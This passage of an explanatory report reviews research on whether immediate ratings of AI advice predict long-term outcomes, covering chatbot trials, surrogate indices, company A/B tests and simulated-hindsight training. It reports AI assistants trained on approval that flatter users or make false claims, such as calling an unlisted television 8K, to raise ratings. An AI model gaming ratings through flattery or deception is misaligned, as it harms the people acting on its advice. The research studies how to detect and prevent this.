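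Conversation topic had a small effect. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. Compared with people in a separate study who had only one conversation, the emotional group did about as well and the political group did better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than doing direct harm. The comparison between studies is weaker than the others because participants were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

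*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness fell very slightly across the groups, but so did time with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, had caused these changes.

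The differences between groups were also small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than people who used text. This estimate adjusts for how long people used ChatGPT each day, but the voices led people to talk for longer. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can bring back some of the bias that randomisation removed.

The trial's best-known result is observational. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. Heavy use may have caused this, but someone whose partner moved out in the second week might also have become lonelier and so talked to ChatGPT more.

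*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) combined five studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week experiment with a representative sample of Americans. During the experiment, users of a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they became less satisfied with their real social lives. Most people given a choice of response styles still preferred the sycophantic one. They said it made them feel understood, and did not prefer it for the quality of its advice. People therefore preferred a style that left users less satisfied with their social lives, although this does not prove that their friendships got worse.

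A study can follow people over time without measuring whether they benefit. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Each day, they measured perceptions such as how useful people found the AI and how close they felt to it. These perceptions changed mainly with repeated use, and personalising the AI made less difference. The researchers did not check later whether anyone's relationships had improved. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), people encouraged to use AI for support over five weeks became more comfortable asking it for help, which could be good or bad for them.

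### A well-being app for students

The most favourable results come from an app built to improve well-being. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to get access to an app called Flourish immediately or join a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks how users feel and suggests activities, many of them away from the screen, such as complimenting someone or going for a walk.

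After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive emotions than the others, by a third of a standard deviation. They had also gained more in resilience and belonging, and their loneliness had fallen further. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in their studies.

Several of these gains only just reached statistical significance, and comparing the app with a waiting list makes a benefit easier to show. Students with the app knew they were receiving something meant to help, which can change how people answer a questionnaire. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge this. Two of them work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares.

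Flourish's results may differ from those of GPT-4o's advice on personal problems because of the app's design, its six weeks of repeated use or the students themselves. The control groups also differed. Flourish was compared with a waiting list, while the UK trial compared GPT-4o's advice with AI chats about hobbies, which may have made Flourish look better relative to the advice.

### A year with Character.AI

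Only one of these studies followed people for as long as a year. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to AI personas such as fictional characters, romantic partners and mentors. They surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. The study was observational, so the researchers did not assign anyone to use the app more or less.

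People who used the app intensively at the start were more likely to be using it a year later. Among those who answered both surveys, using the app more intensively, using it more for companionship and sharing more personal matters at the follow-up were all linked to slightly lower well-being, after controlling for well-being at the start. People who used the app in these ways also spent less time with others in person, which accounted for much of the link.

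The associations were weak. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive than average at the start would be expected to have well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later because of continued use. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the second survey measured app use, time with others and well-being at the same time. People may have turned to the app because their social lives had already shrunk. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer that survey, and they may have fared differently from those who did.

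### Which studies could test immediate ratings?

The table lists the main studies that measured something about people's lives or abilities after they used an AI. All were randomised except the Character.AI study.

| Study | Horizon | Later outcome | Result | Early judgements of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2 to 3 weeks | Well-being | No detectable difference from talking about hobbies | Ratings straight after the conversation |
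| Otis and colleagues | 2 months | Revenue and profits | No clear average effect; weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse | None reported |
| Bastani and colleagues | After each practice session | Test without AI | 17% worse after using GPT Base; little or no harm from GPT Tutor | Students' views of how much they had learned |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Emotional and social health | No detectable benefit from a warmer AI | Ratings after every conversation |
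| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Loneliness, time with others, dependence | Small differences between versions; heavier users lonelier (observational) | General perceptions of the chatbot |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Satisfaction with social life | Lower with a sycophantic AI | Preferred style of reply |
| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | Well-being, depression, anxiety | Modest gains in well-being; none detected in depression or anxiety | Comments after the last week only |
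| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | Well-being | Slightly lower with sustained heavy use (observational) | None reported |

The trials by Luettgau and Kirk are the best tests of whether immediate ratings predict later well-being, because both collected ratings of conversations and measured the same people's well-being weeks later.

In the UK trial, participants rated how concrete, safe, valuable and surprising the advice was, among other qualities, and whether they intended to follow it. Those who intended to follow it were much more likely to say later that they had, and those who found it surprising were somewhat more likely to. The other ratings did not improve predictions of adherence beyond these two. In an exploratory analysis, people more often followed advice from conversations in which GPT-4o had flattered them. Asking users right away whether they intend to follow advice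 can therefore help predict whether they will, but a company that rewarded this intention could end up rewarding flattery.

Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of the question matters. People found the warmer AI more likeable and engaging but no more helpful, and at the end of the month it had done no more for their well-being. People who discussed emotional matters liked the AI more on the first day than people who discussed politics. Averaged over the month, though, they rated it 4 points less helpful, and their emotional health was slightly worse. In both comparisons, ratings of helpfulness matched the later outcome better than ratings of enjoyment did. But the gap in helpfulness between the topics grew by about 5 points over the month, so first-day helpfulness ratings would have shown little of it.

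Two comparisons are too few to establish a rule, and both use the average ratings of whole groups. Neither trial's main results show whether the people who rated an AI higher were better off weeks later, although the researchers collected the data needed to check.

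## Can early signals predict late outcomes?

A trial of a cancer drug can take years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers often check in the meantime whether tumours shrink. They use tumour size as a surrogate, an early measurement that takes the place of a late outcome. If some early signal could take the place of long-term benefit, a company could judge its assistant's advice within weeks, without waiting to see whether Ruth's business survived.

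### What a surrogate must do

A signal can correlate with good outcomes and still be a bad surrogate for them. Users who rate advice highly may do better later because they had more money or fewer problems to begin with. In that case, raising the ratings would not improve outcomes.

Ross Prentice, a statistician, proposed a stricter standard in 1989. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, explains that he wanted a surrogate to give "unambiguous information" about whether treatments differ in their effect on the outcome that matters. To apply his criterion to an assistant, let *W* be the version a person gets, *S* the early signals, *Y* the late outcome, and *X* what the company knew about the person beforehand. The criterion is

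P(*Y* | *S*, *X*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*, *X*).

To stand in for a late outcome, early signals must predict it. And once we know a person's background and early signals, knowing which version of the product they used must not improve the prediction.

Hearts would probably fail this test. Ruth gave a heart to the assistant that encouraged her to resign. Some people in her position would also have given a heart to a version that advised them to test demand first, and they would have been less likely to lose $35,000. So two similar people who both gave hearts have different prospects, depending on which version they used.

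A surrogate can fail because the treatment also affects the outcome in ways the surrogate doesn't measure. Smaller classes, for example, may raise pupils' later earnings through social skills that test scores do not capture. A surrogate can also fail because something unmeasured affects both it and the outcome. For example, people with more free time may use a product more and stay with it longer. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines for medical trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

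### The surrogate index

A single signal is unlikely to capture everything an assistant does to someone's life, but several together might come closer. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them by how well they predict the late outcome. The method starts with past data on people whose early signals and late outcomes are both known. From these data, researchers estimate

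*h*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*],

the average late outcome of people with signals *s* and background *x*. They then run a new experiment, calculate *h* for each participant as soon as the early signals arrive, and compare the averages:

predicted effect = average *h* with the new version − average *h* with the old version.

Suppose a company followed users with credit-card debt for three years. Other things equal, those who set up an automatic payment within two weeks of the advice paid $600 less interest, and those who wrote a budget paid $100 less. In a new A/B test, version B raises the share who set up a payment by 5 percentage points and the share who write a budget by 10. The index predicts a saving of 0.05 × $600 + 0.10 × $100 = $40 per user, and the company has this figure after two weeks instead of three years.

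The method requires past data that include the late outcome, but the data need not show which version of the assistant each person used. A company can use one long follow-up for many later experiments, but a company that has never followed its users cannot use the method.

The prediction equals the true effect under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The version a person gets must be unrelated to how that person would otherwise have fared, given their background. An A/B test guarantees this by assigning versions at random.
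- **Surrogacy.** This is Prentice's criterion. Whatever the new version does to people's lives must show up in the early signals. If version B also persuades some users to take out a risky loan, and the company records only payments and budgets, the $40 is wrong.
- **Comparability.** People with the same signals and background must have the same expected outcome in the past data as in the new experiment. This could fail for a chatbot if its early users were unusually good with money, if interest rates have changed, or if people now set up payments because the assistant nags them and cancel them a month later. The past data must also include people with signals like those in the new experiment.

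Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets alone are not enough to determine whether the assumptions hold, because neither contains the version, the signals and the late outcome for the same people. If surrogacy or comparability fails, the calculation still gives the new version's effect on a weighted summary of early signals, which may be useful but isn't the effect on users' finances. Statisticians are trying to relax the assumptions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), for instance, proposes a method for cases where an unmeasured trait distorts the relationship between the signals and the outcome.

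### Nine years of employment from eighteen months of data

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in the late 1980s gave some people access to the programme, and researchers later obtained nine years of employment records. Athey and colleagues treated one site, Riverside, as the new experiment and set aside the late outcomes of its 5,445 participants. Their past data came from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, with no record of who had been in the programme.

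The late outcome was a person's average employment over all 36 quarters, which the programme raised by 6.4 percentage points in Riverside. The table compares two ways of estimating that effect from early data. The simple method assumes that the average effect so far will continue. The index uses employment, earnings and welfare payments so far to predict the nine-year average.

| Quarters of data | Simple method (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
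|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect, while the simple method was off by almost a factor of two. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, so its effect was large early on and later shrank. The index accounted for this because many people at the other sites who found work early did not keep it. Its six-quarter prediction for earnings was also close, at a gain of $239 a quarter compared with a true gain of $249.

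The test was favourable to the method in some ways. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the outcome had already happened. Nobody in the second year could have known that six quarters of data would be enough but three would not. Athey and colleagues also found statistically significant violations of the assumption that Riverside was comparable to the other sites, although these made the estimate only slightly less accurate.

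The accuracy also depends on assumptions that the early data alone cannot support. When the researchers dropped the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data were compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Without the comparability assumption, the range was −7.6 to +19.4 points. Both ranges include zero, so the data could not show whether the programme had helped.

An AI company would find it harder to repeat this success. The state recorded both early and later employment, which are the same kind of outcome measured at different times, whereas a thumbs-up on career advice doesn't measure how the user's career is going.

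### What technology companies predict

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied tests that compared 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with existing ones. They used the first 14 days of a daily metric, which they do not name, to predict its average over 63 days. In about 95% of cases, the prediction led to the same statistical conclusion as waiting the full 63 days: a significant gain, a significant loss or neither.

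This figure sounds better than it is because about 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have matched about 79% of them. Two other figures matter more for launch decisions. Of the versions that would have launched based on the index, 79% also showed a significant gain at two months, and these made up 65% of all versions with such a gain. None of the versions that would have launched proved significantly harmful to the metric.

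Shorter tests may still be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the good versions. The researchers calculated that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many improvements, and that shortening tests could free up enough capacity to run up to four times as many tests. An entertainment company that misses a good change loses some viewing. The calculation is less reassuring for medical or financial advice, where the metric may not record the harm from a bad launch.

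*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments at Google in which the late outcome was whether users had learned to ignore adverts. The experiments typically lasted about three months, during which some people saw more adverts or worse ones. Afterwards, the researchers showed everyone the same adverts, so any remaining difference in clicks came from what people had learned earlier. They also tracked this learning as it happened by comparing, each day, people who had been seeing the changed adverts for weeks with a new random group who saw them only that day.

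People who had seen poor adverts became less willing to click on any advert. The researchers built a model that predicted this change from early measures of quality, such as how relevant an advert was and how good the page it linked to was. Google later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The results were good for users and the business, although short tests might have favoured showing more adverts.

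An AI company could use the same design by giving two groups different assistants for three months and then giving both the same one, to see whether one group had become more dependent or worse at spotting bad advice. Google's outcome was still a form of engagement, but unlike a first click, it reflected people's experience with what they had clicked on.

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding new podcasts on Spotify that people will keep returning to. The late outcome was the number of days on which someone listened to a podcast in the 59 days after first trying it. For a typical show, the average was only 3.4 days. The researchers used past shows to learn how listening on each day related to listening on the others, then updated their prediction for each new show daily. With ten days of data, the predictions were fairly accurate.

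*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulation of a system that judged podcasts only by whether people came back the next day. That system did about as well as the paper's own method for the first month, then stopped improving because it had settled on shows that won a second visit but not a lasting audience. The paper's method, which kept using new information, came close to an imaginary system that knew the 59-day result at once. The paper also reports that a two-month test on hundreds of millions of users showed large improvements, and that Spotify now uses the method for its podcast recommendations.

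*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested whether early signals could stand in for revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index, which predicts the late outcome from early signals, were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual 18-month revenue. But choosing whom to target by revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Early signals can therefore help predict a late outcome even when they are poor goals to optimize for.

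| Study | Early signals | Late outcome | Was it benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athey and colleagues, job training | Employment, earnings and welfare over 18 months | Employment over 9 years | Largely, since the programme aimed to get people into work |
| Zhang and colleagues, Netflix | 14 days of a daily metric | The same metric over 63 days | No, a product metric |
| Hohnhold and colleagues, Google | Quality of adverts and the pages behind them | Willingness to click on adverts after about 3 months | No, later engagement |
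| McDonald and colleagues, Spotify | Listening so far, updated daily | Days of listening out of 59 | No, later engagement |
| *Targeting for long-term outcomes* | Early customer data | Revenue over 18 months | No, income for the company |

The four company studies show that early behaviour can predict later behaviour. The equivalent for an AI company would be to predict retention from hearts, but retention is itself an imperfect measure of good advice.

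### How often do early results point the wrong way?

If early and late effects nearly always had the same sign, a company wouldn't need elaborate methods. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed this question. Most thought the sign rarely reversed. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the metric the company cares about in the long run.

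Some of the exceptions involve changes to content quality, which makes them relevant to advice. Facebook removed some quality rules, including rules against clickbait, from its ranking of posts for a random group of users. These users were more active on most measures after a month, but less active than other users after two years. YouTube did the reverse and ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but had risen above that of the comparison group after three months.

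Replacing frank advice with flattery is also a change in quality, so the reassuring general rule may not apply to it. Facebook and YouTube could see the reversal in their usage figures because people eventually tired of bad content. But someone who never connects a loss with the advice that caused it has no reason to use an assistant less.

The evidence that reversals are rare is also selective. Companies usually stop a test early if the first results are clearly bad, so they seldom learn whether a change that looked harmful would have helped later. Dana's assistant is an example. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. They mention chatbots only briefly, saying that a similar problem may arise when a company adjusts a language model or its standing instructions.

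### Drugs that improved the early sign and raised deaths

Medicine has a well-known case of a surrogate that failed. Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats, and those who do are at greater risk of sudden death. It seemed reasonable to expect that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did.

*Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients who had entered the trial by the end of March 1989. In a preliminary phase, one of three drugs suppressed the extra beats of 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the three drugs, died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking matching placebos (3.0%). The investigators stopped the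 encainide and flecainide part of the trial.

Every patient in the main trial had already shown the early improvement, so a regulator who relied on the heart recordings would have counted the drugs as a success in all of them. The link between extra beats and sudden death was real, but the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the recordings did not capture. In Prentice's terms, the treatment a patient received was still a strong predictor of their chances of survival after accounting for the early sign.

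*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too broadly, to patients with kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. Whether a surrogate worked or failed in one group, applying that finding to another group requires assuming that the two are comparable.

### A flattering chatbot

The same failure could happen with a chatbot, as in this invented case. A company checks on users of its old assistant a year after they received advice. The 60% who gave the advice a thumbs-up are doing 0.3 standard deviations better than those who did not. The gap exists because the assistant was frank. People with sound plans heard good news and mostly approved, while many people with weak plans heard bad news and did not.

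The company then tests a new assistant that flatters people, and approval rises to 70%. The index multiplies the increase by the difference in outcomes and predicts an improvement of 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations.

In fact, the new assistant gives different advice only to the additional 10% of users who approve. These users have weak plans. The old assistant talked them out of the worst mistakes, but the new one praises their plans, and their outcomes fall by half a standard deviation. The true effect over all users is 0.10 × (−0.5) = −0.05 standard deviations.

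| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approve | 60% | 70% |
| Average outcome of users who approve | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Average outcome of users who do not | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Average outcome of all users | 0 | −0.05 |
| Effect that the index predicts | – | +0.03 |

Both of the doubtful assumptions fail. A person who approves of the new assistant can expect worse outcomes than one who approved of the old one, so approval does not capture the full effect of the change. Approval also no longer predicts outcomes the way it did in the past data.

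A larger sample would only make the company more confident of the wrong answer. By the earlier formula, about 350 users per arm are enough to detect a ten-point rise in approval, but detecting the true loss of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 late outcomes per arm. Sigerson and colleagues warn of this false precision, because the usual confidence interval around an index accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the index's assumptions are wrong.

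### Why optimising on a surrogate weakens it

The table also shows that approval is a weaker signal of outcomes with the new assistant. With the old assistant, users who approved did 0.30 standard deviations better than those who did not. With the new one, the difference is only 0.19, because the users who approve now include those the assistant misled.

Suppose the company tries to fix the problem by updating its index with the new data, then tests an even more flattering version that wins over another 10% of users and harms each of them by the same amount. The updated index predicts a gain of 0.019, but the true effect is again −0.05. Users who approve now do better than those who do not by an average of only 0.10. Because this advantage has shrunk but stayed positive, the index still predicts gains from more flattery.

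An assistant can earn approval by giving better advice or by pleasing people. A company that tests dozens of versions and keeps the most popular one selects for both. If pleasing people is easier, most of the added approval will come from that. The past data come from a time when the company was not pushing approval up so hard, so they are weak evidence of whether approval gained this way predicts later outcomes. Similarly, Meta chose heart reactions as a training signal because they were linked to retention, and the resulting assistant said goodbye too often.

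The experts at the workshop call this "metric gaming". In one of their examples, a company finds that people who are active on day 7 are more likely to be active on day 60. It then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but its old relationship with activity on day 60 no longer holds.

Using several signals makes it harder to raise them without improving the outcome they are meant to predict. Athey and colleagues give the example of adverts. When adverts are informative, people who click on them are more likely to buy, so clicks predict sales. A clickbait advert gets clicks without creating interest in the product. Also measuring how long people then spend on the seller's website would reveal some of the difference. But a company that optimises for both signals may eventually find a way to raise both without raising sales.

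A better remedy is to learn the relationship from past experiments, by checking whether versions that raised approval also improved late outcomes, rather than whether users who approve do better. In the invented case, a single long experiment would have shown that approval and late outcomes moved in opposite directions. Netflix has used past experiments this way to build a measure for its long-term goal. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the company used data from 123 A/B tests, chosen for their similarity to future ones, and had since calculated the new measure for 257 tests.

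This approach can show a link between ratings and outcomes even when the versions being tested affected neither. One group may by chance contain more contented people, who give higher ratings and also do better later, and across many small experiments these chance differences make the two appear related. One solution is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then compare the estimated effect on ratings in one half with the estimated effect on outcomes in the other. Chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, so they no longer produce a false link.

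The main obstacle is a shortage of long experiments. A company needs at least as many of them as there are signals in its index, and many more for a precise answer. Few platforms have enough, even though the largest run over 10,000 short experiments a year. Observational methods don't require experiments, but they can be badly wrong. When researchers compared several of these methods with a 21-month experiment on adverts at the music service Pandora, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

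### Signals closer to the outcome

A company can also look for early signals that are harder to raise without helping people, such as changes in what someone believes, which options they consider and what they then do. Advice usually affects late outcomes through these changes, whereas a rating is a side effect of the conversation.

Beliefs are the quickest to check. After a conversation about debt, the company could ask a user how much interest they will pay on their current plan and compare the answer with the correct figure. Flattering the user would not make the answer more accurate. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, an ordinary AI made people's decisions more accurate on tasks with a right answer, so short studies can detect such effects. But the important beliefs often can't be checked yet, as when nobody could have told Ruth for certain how many families would buy her dinners.

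A company could also record whether a user considered a good alternative. Before deciding, Ruth and Dana could each list the options they see and say what would change their minds. Dana would mention a trial at weekends, and Ruth might not. This signal would have favoured the better of the two conversations on the first day. But it is easy to abuse, because an assistant could list ten options for everyone and leave them more confused.

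Acting on the advice is the early signal closest to the outcome, since most advice can't help people who ignore it. But it is a poor signal unless we know what the person did. Ruth acted more decisively than Dana when she resigned. In the Kenyan trial, struggling owners seem to have lost money because they acted on suggestions to cut prices or advertise. A useful record would therefore include the step the person took, whether it suited their situation, and whether they could still reverse it. Dana's two weekends of sales would rate better on reversibility than Ruth's resignation.

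These signals are plausible candidates, but they need to be validated because the heart drugs were plausible too. A company would have to randomise people between versions, record the signals and then measure the late outcomes anyway. It could then check Prentice's criterion directly by testing whether the version still helps to predict the outcome among people with the same signals and background. When Athey and colleagues did this for job training, the programme had a leftover effect of 5.2 percentage points after they accounted for signals from one quarter, and only 0.4 points after they accounted for six quarters.

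A small leftover effect is reassuring only if the experiment is large enough to detect a bigger one. By the earlier formula, ruling out a leftover harm of 0.05 standard deviations would take roughly 6,300 outcomes per arm. If 40% of users answer the follow-up, that means almost 16,000 users per arm. Signals that predict the outcome well would reduce these numbers somewhat.

The company should also include some versions that differ mainly in warmth, praise or persistence, within limits it would accept for any user. If every version raises the signal by improving the advice, the experiment cannot show what happens when flattery raises it. Later versions will raise the signal in new ways, so the company would need to repeat the experiment from time to time.

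A surrogate that works for one kind of advice may not work for another. The workshop's experts similarly warned about applying an index from experiments on notifications to experiments on ranking. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of surrogates that have matched late outcomes in several studies. For AI advice, debt and exam preparation would be sensible starting points, because account records and exam results can provide the late outcome within a year or two. Career advice would take longer to study, and researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a good career.

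## Can simulated hindsight or expert judgement replace waiting?

A company that checks early signals against real outcomes still has to wait for those outcomes at least once. Some researchers try to avoid the wait by having an AI model simulate the consequences of the advice, or by asking experts or other AI models to judge from the text alone how much good the advice will do.

### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

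Someone who rates advice on the spot must predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. An assistant trained on such ratings can therefore improve its score by making people too optimistic. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting ratings after a simulated outcome instead, so that nobody has to wait for the real outcome or suffer from it.

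They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Let *s* be a possible state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution a buyer needs. Let *z* be the buyer's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what she does next. *U*(*s*, *z*) is the benefit she can expect if the world is in state *s* and she acts on *z*. Then

foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) *U*(*s*, *z*)

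hindsight value = Σ *w*(*s*) *U*(*s*, *z*),

where each sum runs over the possible states, *b*(*s*) is the probability the buyer gives to a state after the conversation, and *w*(*s*) is the probability a simulator gives to it. The conversation affects *z* in both formulas, as it should, because advice works by changing what people do. But it also affects *b*, so an assistant can raise the foresight value simply by changing what the buyer believes.

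In one test case, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Sets A and C are both 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Set B costs $1,010, but its listing does not give a resolution. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B was 8K, while one trained on hindsight ratings recommended C. Suppose that 20% of such unlisted sets are 8K, and that a purchase scores 1 if it meets the customer's need and −1 if it does not. If the assistant's claim makes her 95% sure that B is 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60.

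For this to work, the simulator's input must exclude the assistant's reply. If it included the claim that set B is 8K, the simulator might treat the claim as fact and produce a delighted customer. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator may still be wrong about televisions, but the assistant cannot increase its reward through false optimism, because its reply doesn't affect the simulation.

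They also prove that if each month counts for a fraction γ of the month before, an evaluator who sees *N* months ahead can misjudge the difference between two outcomes by at most γ^(*N*+1) of the largest possible difference. With γ = 0.9, the error is at most 25% with a year of hindsight and 7% with two years. A year of hindsight would have missed the closure of Ruth's business, which happened after 14 months.

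### Training on simulated customers

The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each case, the assistant saw a table listing the price and eight features of each of three options. The customer could not see the features and had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose between the assistants of two competing stores. The researchers trained small assistants on 10,000 such choices.

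They measured "true utility" directly from the table. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying twice as much as necessary scored 0.5.

After training on immediate ratings, one assistant had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. After training on simulated hindsight, its rating was 0.41 and true utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, much weaker model simulated the outcomes. A rough simulator can therefore prevent most of the harm, at least when the right answer can be looked up in a table.

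Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. On a test of detecting false answers to general questions, the accuracy of a model trained on immediate shopping ratings fell from 57% to 50%, while a model trained on hindsight scored 58%.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States for an online experiment with ten shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on simulated hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service out of five. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

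| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical. Their spread suggests that a company would need about 6,200 users per arm to detect the difference, which favoured the worse assistant. The hindsight ratings favoured the better assistant, and about 25 users per arm would be enough to detect that difference.

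Immediate ratings were also correlated with true utility for the assistant trained on hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the other assistant. Immediate ratings thus seem more informative when an assistant has not learned to mislead the people giving them.

The experiment is a good test of whether the training made the assistant more honest, but a weaker one of whether simulated hindsight can replace waiting, because participants learned the product's actual features, not a simulated outcome. They typically finished in five minutes and had nothing at stake in the purchase. Nobody compared their ratings of a simulated future with their later ratings of the real one.

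The researchers checked whether the model that played customers behaved like real ones. In ten scenarios with 30 people each, the model always preferred the same store as the majority. But with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%, and the scenarios were again about shopping.

### Choices without a right answer

Even in shopping, simulated hindsight can miss bad advice. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on hindsight recommended the $950 model as the only suitable one, and she bought it. Hindsight would show that it had adjustable racks. The purchase scores 770 / 950 = 0.81 on the researchers' measure, but the customer has no reason to complain because she never hears about the cheaper model.

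Liang and colleagues explain that the simulated customer had learned only about the product she bought. They found that showing customers the full table brought ratings and utility closer together. Real hindsight never shows how the alternatives would have turned out, though. Ruth finds out how her business went, but not what would have happened if she had tested demand first.

A simulator could in principle supply this missing comparison by generating a thousand futures for Ruth after the encouraging reply and a thousand after the cautious one, then comparing the averages. This would show both paths and average out luck, neither of which a real follow-up of one person can do. But the simulated futures would depend on the simulator's information about home-cooked dinners, Ruth's town and Ruth herself.

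Errors in that information can distort training even if the simulator never sees the reply. Suppose that, compared with keeping her job, Ruth would gain $60,000 if the business succeeded and lose $35,000 if it failed. If 30% of such businesses succeed, resigning would lose her $6,500 on average (0.3 × $60,000 − 0.7 × $35,000 = −$6,500). If the simulator uses a 50% chance of success instead, resigning appears to gain her $12,500 on average, and training rewards any reply that gets her to resign. Exaggerating her prospects no longer affects the rating directly, but steering her towards a choice that the simulator overrates still raises it.

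Judging advice also requires deciding what counts as a good outcome. The shoppers had a stated requirement and wanted to pay as little as possible, so the researchers could calculate a score. Someone choosing a career may care about income, free time, status and living near family, and may weigh them differently at 45 than at 25. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that any attempt to train for the long term must state whose welfare it serves, over what period and according to which values. Liang and colleagues suggest adding a model of each user's preferences, because people can value the same outcome differently. An assistant would have to learn those preferences from the user, who may not know them yet.

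### Simulating people

The simulated person is a particular weakness of such a simulation. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had AI models play students with a specific misconception, then gave them feedback. Feedback that addressed the misconception changed the models' answers barely more than feedback about a different one. After either kind, the models tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem afresh. If a simulated Ruth did the same, she would drop her mistaken belief whatever the assistant told her, so good and bad advice would appear equally safe.

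*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method for correcting some of these errors. The method compares a simulated conversation with the real one and uses the differences to improve the description the model uses to play that user. A company already has the real conversation, so it can do this immediately, but to check a simulated second year of business in the same way, it would need records of real second years.

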